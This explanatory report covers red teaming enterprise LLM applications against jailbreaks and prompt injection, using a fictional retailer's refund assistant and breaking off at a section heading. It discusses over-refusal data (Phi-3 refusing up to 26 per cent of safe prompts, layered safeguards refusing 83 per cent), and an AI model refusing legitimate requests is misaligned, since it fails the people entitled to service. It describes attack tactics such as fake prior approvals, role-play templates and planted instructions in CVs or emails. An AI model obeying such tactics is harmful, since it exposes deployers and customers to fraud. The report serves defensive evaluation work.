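# How red teaming improves the resilience of enterprise LLM applications to jailbreaks

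## Enterprise LLM applications, jailbreaks and red teaming

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes a likely continuation of a text, piece by piece. Companies use LLMs to build products such as assistants that answer customers, search internal documents or handle routine office work. An LLM application is the whole product, including its instructions, data sources, tools and safeguards. The deployer is the company that builds the application, and the provider is the company that trains and hosts the underlying model. Because an LLM application takes requests in ordinary language, people can try to argue or trick it into breaking its rules. A jailbreak is an input that succeeds in doing this. Red teaming means deliberately attacking one's own system, using people or programs that report what worked, so that the owner can fix weaknesses before someone else exploits them.

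### The parts of an LLM application

An imaginary retailer puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about deliveries and returns, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to £100 without staff approval. The retailer rents the underlying model from a provider rather than training its own, and exchanges text with it over the internet.

When a customer asks where a parcel is, the retailer's software builds one text from its standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the new message and any order records or help pages that look relevant. The model then outputs either an answer for the customer or a request to run a tool, such as the refund function with an order number and an amount. If it requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The US National Institute of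 Standards and Technology, which publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, calls an application that works in this loop an agent (NIST, 2025).

| Part | In the retailer's assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the assembled text; writes the answer or the tool request | The provider trains and hosts it; the deployer chooses it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, refund policy and topics to avoid | Deployer |
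| Retrieved documents | Order records and help pages | The deployer picks the sources, but outsiders may have written some of the text |
| Tools | Order lookup and refund function | Deployer |
| Filters | Separate programs or models that screen messages on the way in and replies on the way out | Both: the provider has built-in filters and the deployer can add its own |
| Permissions | Whose orders the tools may open, how much they may refund | Deployer |

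Microsoft, which sells both hosted models and finished assistants, divides the security work into three layers: the AI platform, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. When a company builds its own application on a hosted model, as the retailer does, Microsoft makes that company responsible for securing the application and its usage. A retailer that bought a finished assistant would leave more of this work to the vendor. However, a weakness in a widely used model can affect every application that uses it, as NIST points out. Each application also adds risks that the model alone doesn't have, such as access to customer records.

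The refund limit illustrates the deployer's share. The retailer can put the £100 limit in the system prompt, but there it is only one of many influences on the model's output, and a customer's messages can override it. Putting the limit in the refund function prevents this, because the function will reject a larger sum regardless of the model's output.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

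A customer who persuades a retailer's assistant to send a refund to an unapproved gift card, or to write abuse in the retailer's name, has jailbroken it. Some definitions are narrower. NIST reserves "jailbreak" for attacks on the restrictions that govern a model's output, and puts a user's manipulation of tools under the broader heading of direct prompting attacks. The wider sense suits a company better because its rules concern refunds and customer data at least as much as forbidden topics.

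*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes users who try to manipulate a customer service agent with strict refund or cancellation rules for their own benefit. The paper's automated attackers, which planned their persuasion around the agent's policy, did better than standard jailbreak methods such as ready-made role-play prompts and emotional pressure.

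A real customer would seldom have the policy in front of them. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the closest published match to the retailer's assistant, uses a second model to play customers who want something the policy forbids but never see the policy itself. The test takes place in a simulated shop with a written policy, 33 tools and a working database. The simulated customer has a cover story and a set of escalating tactics, including urgency, claims of authority and a supposed earlier approval by another agent, and it chooses its next step based on the assistant's replies. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund on a new gift card, sent to an outside email address, without the approval that the policy requires.

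The six models that played the assistant, all from 2025 and 2026, failed in 28 per cent (Claude Opus 4.8) to 48 per cent (Mistral Large 3) of attacked conversations. When the simulated customer had the same goal and facts but no prescribed tactics, Opus 4.8 failed in only 12 per cent. The average failure rate across the six models rose from 39 to 56 per cent when the assistant had first completed an unrelated, legitimate task for the customer. The researchers also sent the policy again just before the attack on two of the models, but this did not lower their combined failure rate, which was 50 per cent without the reminder and 51 per cent with it.

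These rates are higher than the share of conversations with a forbidden action because they also count cases where the assistant resists the attack but then fails to carry out a permitted request. In many scenarios, the customer makes such a request after running out of tactics. This standard is stricter than the attack success rate, the usual measure of how often attacks reach their goal.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and the model acts on them when it processes the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter gets a corrupted score. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative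 AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own red team, describes the same attack on an assistant that summarises email, where a scammer's message carries a hidden instruction to show the reader a malicious link. At the retailer, the instructions might be in a delivery note that a courier typed into an order record, or in a comment under a help page.

Jailbreaks and injections call for different responses. Against a jailbreak, it is enough for the assistant to refuse the forbidden part of the customer's request. In an injection, the customer is innocent and still needs to know where the parcel is, so the assistant should ignore the planted text and finish the task. Shutting down would protect the retailer but fail the customer. A user attempting a jailbreak also sees every refusal and can try again at once, while someone who plants text in a document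 usually has to write it in advance and may never see the reply.

Much of the best evidence on attacks and fixes concerns prompt injection. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two standard agent benchmarks published in 2024, both place their attacks in outside content. These results only partly apply to jailbreaks, so the sections below name the kind of attack each study tested.

### Why a model can be talked out of its rules

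Conventional software can keep commands apart from data. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form, was once a common way to break into websites. It is now rare, largely because programmers can pass the form's contents to the database in a way that prevents them from running as commands. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent safeguard. The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the order record as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can label the parts, and providers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user and the user over retrieved text. But the model learns this order only as a tendency, and nothing in its construction enforces it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that developers should treat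 the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component whose privileges an outsider can trick it into using on the outsider's behalf.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured role confusion inside several models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different labels (system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and so on), then trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. On real conversations, however, they responded to style. In one exchange about gardening, the classifiers gave passages from the model's own reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85 per cent under the correct labels, 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent when everything was labelled as the user's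 words. The model's internal activity was nearly the same whether text sounded like a trusted source or carried that source's label.

The confusion matters for security because attacks succeed more often where it is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through injected text, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70 per cent where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but when Ye and colleagues rephrased a set of attacks to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent, which strongly suggests that the confusion helps cause the attacks to succeed.

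Role confusion is a weaker explanation when a customer simply argues for a refund, because the customer is not imitating anyone. NIST lists two other mechanisms, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives arise because training pushes a model both to follow the user's instructions and to respect limits, and an attack can set these goals against each other. Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training is narrower than the training that gave the model its abilities. A model may then understand a request in a rare language or a cipher but fail to refuse it, because its safety training contained nothing similar.

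Better models are not automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. When Microsoft's red team tested the Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this ability may also make a model easier to jailbreak. Nor can a retailer simply ask for an assistant that nobody can persuade, because much of customer service involves taking people at their word when they report that a parcel never came.

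### Red teaming and related kinds of testing

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the practice to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified systems.

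In computer security, a red team is a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, according to NIST's *red team* glossary entry. Its purpose is to improve the organisation's security by showing what successful attacks would do and which defences work. For LLMs, NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes security red teaming, which looks for breaches such as one customer reading another's address, from content red teaming, which looks for output that the owner does not want. Such output includes promises made on the owner's behalf, such as a discount the shop never approved. NVIDIA regards red teaming as essentially manual work, whereas Microsoft's team relies heavily on automation to cover more attacks and leaves judgement to people. The term now generally covers both manual and automated work.

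A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Anyone can rerun it, and it compares models on a single scale, which red teaming does poorly. But the test cases are published, so a provider can train or patch a model against them. As NVIDIA argues, a perfect score therefore does not show that a model is secure, though a low score does show that it has weaknesses. A red team looks for failures that nobody has listed yet, and a single successful attack proves that a failure is possible. It can also test this particular application, including its refund function and returns policy. The two methods overlap. *TACT-Bench* is a benchmark whose simulated customers adapt to each reply, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that red-team findings can become test cases in later benchmarks.

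Red teaming resembles conventional penetration testing in that the testers have permission to break in. Penetration testers usually find isolated mistakes, such as a wrongly configured access control, which a small change to the code can often fix. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) explain that the cause of an AI model's failure is often hard to find, and that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. Results also vary by chance, so a prompt that works once may fail on the next attempt. The two fields have so far worked separately. In a review that Sinha and colleagues draw on, all 99 papers about AI red teams reported attacks on an AI component, and none of the 69 about conventional red teams did. Attackers, however, target whichever part of an application is weakest. If the refund function never checks who owns an order, a thief can claim another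 customer's refund without a jailbreak.

Red teaming can also test more than the software. NIST's entry for *red team exercise* describes an assessment of both the organisation and its systems. For the retailer, that would include whether anyone in the fraud department notices a run of odd refunds.

Once real customers arrive, the retailer logs conversations and tool requests and monitors them for signs of abuse. An attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, as David C observes, so a series of failed tool requests can give early warning, and the retailer can then block the account or close the gap. Red teaming covers only the attacks the team thought of, against the application as it was when tested. Monitoring can catch attacks that nobody thought of, but only after someone has tried them on the live system. It can also miss fraud, because a refund obtained with a plausible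 lie looks much like an honest one in the logs.

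## How resilience to jailbreaks is measured

Resilience has four parts: how often attacks succeed, how much effort a successful attack takes, how much damage it does, and how long the weakness goes unfixed. Most published tests report only the first, as an attack success rate, because it is the easiest to measure. But a company that tracks only this rate can lower it while making its application less safe.

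Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on the retailer's refund function before anyone notices, 1 per cent of them succeed, and each success takes the full £100 the function allows. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × £100, or £100. The retailer then switches to a better model and the success rate halves to 0.5 per cent, so a manager raises the refund limit to £500. The expected loss is now 100 × 0.005 × £500, or £250.

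Repair time affects the same calculation by changing the number of attempts. At ten attempts a day, a weakness that stays open for ten days is exposed to 100 attempts, and one closed after two days is exposed to 20. Defenses that lower the attack success rate can also take longer to repair. A rule in the system prompt is weak protection, but the retailer can reword it the same afternoon. An outside vendor's filter may stop more attacks, but the retailer may have to wait for the vendor's next release to address those that still get through.

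The effort an attack requires determines who can carry it out. If a skilled attacker takes two days to find a way around the refund rules and then posts the method on a forum, anyone can copy the attack in a minute, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Some testers measure effort as the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak. The research organisation FAR.AI measures it in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok in its weakest domain for $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These prices concern the providers' safeguards against catastrophic misuse, so a retailer can't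 use them to work out what it costs to extract an unapproved refund.

### Repeated attempts and clean test results

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
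|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Halving the success rate per attempt from 1 to 0.5 per cent nearly halves the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Over 100 attempts, that chance falls only from 63 to 39 per cent, and over 1,000 it barely changes. The lower rate roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success, from 69 to 139. It also halves the expected number of successes, which is the relevant measure for the retailer when each success costs a capped refund. If a single success would expose the whole customer database, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one.

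Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 failed attacks, the retailer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But at a rate just under 1 per cent, someone with 100 attempts would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the red team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

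The limit also applies only to attacks like those the team tried. Running one role-play prompt 300 times gives a limit for that prompt, and running 300 different attacks from a public collection gives a limit for that collection. Neither test gives a limit for a new attack designed for this particular assistant.

### The CAISI hijacking study

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how large this difference can be in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), which concerns indirect prompt injection. CAISI used the AgentDojo benchmark, which researchers at ETH Zurich built to simulate an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack channel and a bank. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task while working on a legitimate task for its user. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has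 since been superseded but was then among the best models at resisting these attacks.

The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the application.

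The model was the same in both measurements. It was much more robust to the old attacks than the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a company comparing the two versions with those attacks would have seen a real improvement but learned very little about how the newer one would do against an attacker who had studied it first. The result depends heavily on who chooses the attacks, which is one reason to ask whether the people who built a defence tested it themselves or outsiders did.

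CAISI also measured success separately for five tasks an attacker might set, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the rate varied widely between tasks, and the damage varied at least as much. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was likely to work and very harmful. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason, because the consequences would be much worse than those of a harmless email.

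When the staff repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every case had the same independent 57 per cent chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be 1 − 0.43^25, which is within one part in a billion of 100 per cent. The cases must therefore have differed in difficulty. For example, both averages would result if the attack never worked in a fifth of cases and worked on 71 per cent of tries in the rest. The real mixture was probably less tidy, but in any such mixture most of the extra attempts add little, because they repeat attacks that have already succeeded or hardly ever do.

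Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this effect for jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have succeeded at least once after N attempts is then approximately 1 − C × N^(−α), where C and α are constants that the researchers estimate from a smaller number of attempts. The more requests there are with a chance of success close to zero, the smaller α is and the less an attacker gains from further attempts. With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts still leave about 40 per cent of the previously unsuccessful requests unsuccessful.

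Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This could save a red team much testing, although the constants in their prediction hold only for the attack, model, judge and set of requests that produced them. They also found that which of two attacks does better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than the more sophisticated ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. A red team that tries each attack only once may therefore focus its repairs on the wrong one.

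### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Success is easy to establish when the attacker wants an action, because the retailer can check its payment records to see whether the refund went out. It is harder to establish when the attacker wants text, such as abuse in the retailer's name or instructions for something dangerous. Having people read thousands of replies is expensive, so testers usually use a judge, a program (often another LLM) that labels each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker.

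Judges differ in what they count as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest used a definition from earlier work or left it to their chosen judge. Wan and colleagues then ran eight judges from this literature on identical replies. For one set of 520 replies from Llama 3, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave an attack success rate of 1.9 per cent, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7 per cent. The first author read all the replies using a written guideline and got 5.0 per cent.

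The two judges made different errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the human reader found, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and because it received each reply without the request, it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. OpenAI's tool rated Llama 3 as weaker than Llama 2, while the HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as weaker, though the HarmBench difference could be chance. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the models, but they come from one person and may also contain errors. A buyer choosing between the two models could have concluded that either was weaker, depending on the judge.

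A reply can also comply with a request but be useless. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer would help the attacker. Its system splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web searches, and checks that the steps are in a workable order. The paper applies this system to samples of 49 to 77 replies that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The system rejected 22, 35 and 51 per cent of the replies from three of the benchmarks and none from the fourth.

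These figures measure disagreement between an automated system and earlier labels, and the system also makes mistakes. When Wu and colleagues tested it on model replies containing deliberate errors, it accepted 42 per cent as successful jailbreaks. That is a substantial error rate, although the other methods they tried did worse, accepting between 57 and 96 per cent.

A wrong answer can also be harmful. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as synthesis routes for chemical weapons, any reply other than a refusal is a failure. The retailer has milder versions of this problem. If a customer talks the assistant into promising a discount code that doesn't exist, the customer gets no discount but has a written promise from the shop. The retailer would probably want to count this as a successful attack. It should decide this before testing starts, because it may be tempted to be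 lenient once it sees the results.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that they did little better than chance on replies to attacks. This looks worse than the results from Wan and colleagues, where all eight judges classed the same 918 of 1,040 replies as failures for the attacker. The results probably differ because the people in the *Coin Flip* study labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. Judges can recognise plain refusals but do badly on the other replies, which determine the attack success rate in a well-defended application.

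Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse, because the formula for k tries also applies to the judge's errors. Suppose an assistant never breaks its rules, but the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of its replies. A tester who makes 100 attempts at each goal and stops at the first flagged reply will report success for 63 per cent of the goals. The *Coin Flip* study found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of the same request. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

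To correct the reported success rate for false alarms, a person reads a sample of the replies that the judge flagged and multiplies the rate by the fraction that really were successes. To find successes that the judge missed, someone also has to read replies that it passed as safe. Few testers do this, because nearly all of those replies are refusals.

Many judges also give different verdicts on the same reply from one run to the next. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated it harmful in all ten of ten runs. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, this lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they turned off randomness in the judge's output. Their test sets were small, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but turning off the randomness takes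 almost no effort. The assistant's replies can also vary between attempts, but a tester who required ten successes in a row there would record a refund attack as a failure even if one attempt had produced a refund.

### When two success rates can be compared

Showing that red teaming has made an application more resilient requires comparing the attack success rate before a repair with the rate after it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) sets out two conditions for such a comparison to be meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates must estimate comparable quantities. This requires stating what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what the attacker is allowed to do. The second, measurement validity, is that the test must measure those quantities accurately.

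Their main example of the first condition is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, in which one method scored 89 per cent and the other 31. The researchers behind the higher-scoring method generated 392 replies to each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and counted a success if the judge accepted it. They generated only one reply per request for the other method. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that the higher-scoring method is better.

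Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works on its own. They sent 160 requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and the model's randomness set high. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other study scored 88 per cent on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the gap between the two figures means little, but a red team that reports the best of many attempts should also report the success rate of plain repetition.

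The same 160 requests show how the second condition can fail. Each was meant to violate a provider's usage policy, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policy forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be fine. A model that answers such requests will get a high attack success rate without having done anything wrong. The retailer would make the same mistake if it counted refunds that its own policy allows as successes for the attacker.

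A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both, because it can make a different mix of errors on each. If a is the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is t × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

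A repair often changes how an assistant writes, which can mislead the judge. Suppose the new version apologises whenever it responds to an unusual request, even when it grants the request. If the judge counts those apologies as refusals, the results will show an improvement that didn't happen. The retailer can guard against this by testing both versions with the same goals, number of attempts and judge, and by having someone read a sample of replies from each.

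### The MLCommons resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, has tried to turn this kind of comparison into a standard test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The requests covered 11 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. The resilience gap is the share of safe replies to the plain requests minus the share under attack. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

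The paired design separates the effect of the jailbreak from the model's ordinary behaviour. For violent crime, 1.56 per cent of replies to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 16.67 per cent under attack. Someone who tested only plain requests would have rated violent crime among the safest categories. Role-play and templates were the most effective kind of attack, with 35.7 per cent of replies unsafe, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for unusual encodings and small changes to the wording.

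The gap has to be read alongside the two rates it compares. A model whose unsafe replies rise from 2 per cent on plain requests to 10 per cent under attack has a larger gap than one that goes from 20 to 22 per cent, but it is still much safer. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell why. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have misclassified the replies.

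The judge's errors are a serious problem. On a set of replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. These error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark. If the judge flagged 37.9 per cent of all safe replies, the measured unsafe rate would be at least 37.9 per cent, but it was 18.65 per cent. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than most. The judge's error rate in the main results is therefore unknown, and Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

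An earlier version of the benchmark had an average gap of 19.8 points for text models. The fall to 7.57 is not evidence of progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since. There is stronger evidence for the general finding that models are less safe under attack. MLCommons reports on its benchmark page that none of 39 models tested matched its ordinary safety rating when attacked.

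The benchmark could help the retailer choose a model, but it tests only single messages and fixed attacks, without tools or the retailer's own rules. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon under every attack in the set may still break those rules by giving refunds to customers who tell a sad story.

### False refusals

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe" and recommend reading resilience scores together with measures of what the system can do. The most direct such measure is the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the application declines. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless request goes unanswered, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused it. This is the right definition for a company because the customer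 gets no answer in either case.

A high refusal rate is easy to misread without this measure. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 refused 99 per cent of harmful requests written in code. The model might have decoded the requests and recognised the harm, or it might have refused anything in code. Either would produce the same refusal rate, so the only way to distinguish them is to test the model on harmless requests in the same code.

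The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that a model with either of two defences refused fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. On XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. A vendor could quote only the first result. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that some defences caused many false refusals on one model and few on another, so the retailer needs to measure the false refusal rate on its own assistant.

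False refusals also accumulate as a company adds safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested several safeguards on 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. With one safeguard at a time, the model refused between 8 and 39 per cent of the requests, and 8 per cent was its refusal rate with no safeguard. With the safeguards combined, the rate reached 83 per cent. These requests were deliberately difficult, and ordinary customers would be refused much less often. But each new layer can refuse harmless requests that the earlier layers let through, and a red team that counts only blocked attacks will miss those refusals.

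Even a small increase in the false refusal rate can affect many people, because honest customers vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, ten of which are attacks, and a new filter cuts the attack success rate from 10 to 5 per cent. The filter prevents one successful attack every two days. If it also adds one percentage point to the false refusal rate, it turns away about 100 honest customers a day. With refunds capped at £100, the filter does more harm than good. It might be worthwhile if each successful attack exposed the customer database.

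The most useful harmless requests for the retailer to test are those that resemble the attacks in its test set. A customer who claims that another agent has already approved a refund may be using a tactic from *TACT-Bench* or may be telling the truth. The retailer can pair each attack with an honest request in similar words, supported by an order record showing that the refund is due. If a repair makes the assistant refuse both, the assistant is reacting to the wording and still isn't checking the record.

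## How a discovered jailbreak becomes a gain in resilience

Red teaming makes the retailer's assistant more resilient to jailbreaks only if the retailer acts on the red team's report.

Suppose the report contains this finding. A tester, logged in as a customer, asks the retailer's assistant to refund a recent order as a new gift card and email it to an address that isn't on the account. The retailer's policy forbids this without staff approval. The tester insists that another agent approved it yesterday, and in 6 of 20 conversations the assistant sends the gift card. Someone who had broken into a customer's account could use the same story to turn recent orders into gift cards worth up to £100 each.

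### From finding to regression test

After finding the weakness, the retailer has to reproduce it, rank it against other findings, diagnose its cause, repair it and retest the assistant. It then keeps the attack as a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that the weakness hasn't returned.

Reproducing a finding takes more than one try because the model's replies vary. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so a team that drops every finding it can't repeat in ten tries will drop some real ones. To run the same test after the repair, the team also needs a record of the whole conversation, the system prompt, the order data and the model version. When more than 100 Salesforce employees attacked a model from xGen, the company's own family of language models, the interface automatically logged their prompts,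 the replies and their feedback. Testers in earlier exercises had found it laborious to paste prompts into a spreadsheet, according to Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety*.

Ranking findings by damage helps engineers fix the most harmful ones first. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming, ranks findings about cyberattacks. Graders score the user's request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the same request look malicious. They then separately score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. The retailer can rank its findings by what one success costs, how many accounts it puts at risk and how easily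 a stranger could copy it, and the gift-card story ranks high on all three.

The repairs the retailer considers depend on its diagnosis. Nobody may ever learn why the model accepted the story in six conversations and rejected it in the other 14, but the rest of the application is easier to inspect. The assistant can't look up approvals, so it can't distinguish a real one from an invented one, and the refund function accepts any email address. Ordinary code can fix both faults. A team that concludes only that the model was too trusting will probably just reword the system prompt.

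The retest should cover the original attack, variations on it, and honest requests that resemble it. Twenty conversations without a successful attack after the repair are weak evidence, because the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Hashemi Rad and colleagues pair their gift-card attack with an honest request in which the same customer returns the same product from the same order, but asks for the refund on a gift card already on file.

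Salesforce learned that it needed a system for analysing results in place before testing began, so that findings could reach the model's builders in time to be useful. It used the findings in safety training for several xGen models and in a prompt injection detector, and analysts also looked for refusals of valid requests. The account gives no attack success rates from before and after the repairs, so it is evidence that the company made them but not of how much they helped.

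### The argument in five premises

The argument that red teaming makes an application more resilient has five premises:

1. The red team finds weaknesses that real attackers would use.
2. The company repairs them.
3. The repairs stop more than the exact prompts the team found.
4. The repairs last.
5. The repairs save more than they cost in false refusals and in risk that moves elsewhere.

All five conditions have to hold. Even a skilled red team doesn't improve resilience if its report goes to a manager who has no engineers available to fix the problems. A fix that stops every attack but also turns away half the customers leaves the retailer worse off than the attacks did.

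Premise 2 can easily fail. The weakness may be in someone else's model, it may have no known fix, or the engineers who could fix it may be needed for new features. Published accounts are good evidence that the cycle can work, but they come mostly from companies that made repairs and wanted to describe them, so we can't reliably judge from them how often it stalls.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3

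Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of small language models, in April 2024. The models are now obsolete, but *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) remains a clear account of a company fixing the weaknesses its red team found. Microsoft called the process a "break-fix" cycle. One team assembled safety data, trained the models on it and used benchmarks to choose promising versions. A central red team, independent of the training team, then attacked those versions. Its findings went into new training data, and the cycle began again.

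The red team played two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, and the other used public jailbreaks, simple encodings or conversations that escalated gradually. Software automated much of this work, and people checked its scoring.

After several rounds, the models produced 75 per cent less harmful content on average. This is good evidence for premise 2, because Microsoft clearly fixed a lot of what the red team reported. It is much weaker evidence of resilience to new attacks, because Microsoft measured the reduction on prompts the red team had used and had built training data for the specific risks the red team reported.

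The final models also refused many harmless requests. Microsoft tested them on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts alongside its 250 safe ones.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, for comparison | 81.5% | 2.4% |

XSTest's safe prompts are designed to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would have met fewer refusals than this. But Llama 3 refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium did and only a fifth as many of the safe ones, which suggests that Microsoft could have reduced false refusals without making its model less safe. It is unclear how many of the false refusals the break-fix cycle caused, because the rates cover only the final models. A company that wants to test premise 5 needs to measure false refusals both before the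 first repair and after the last.

### Constitutional classifiers

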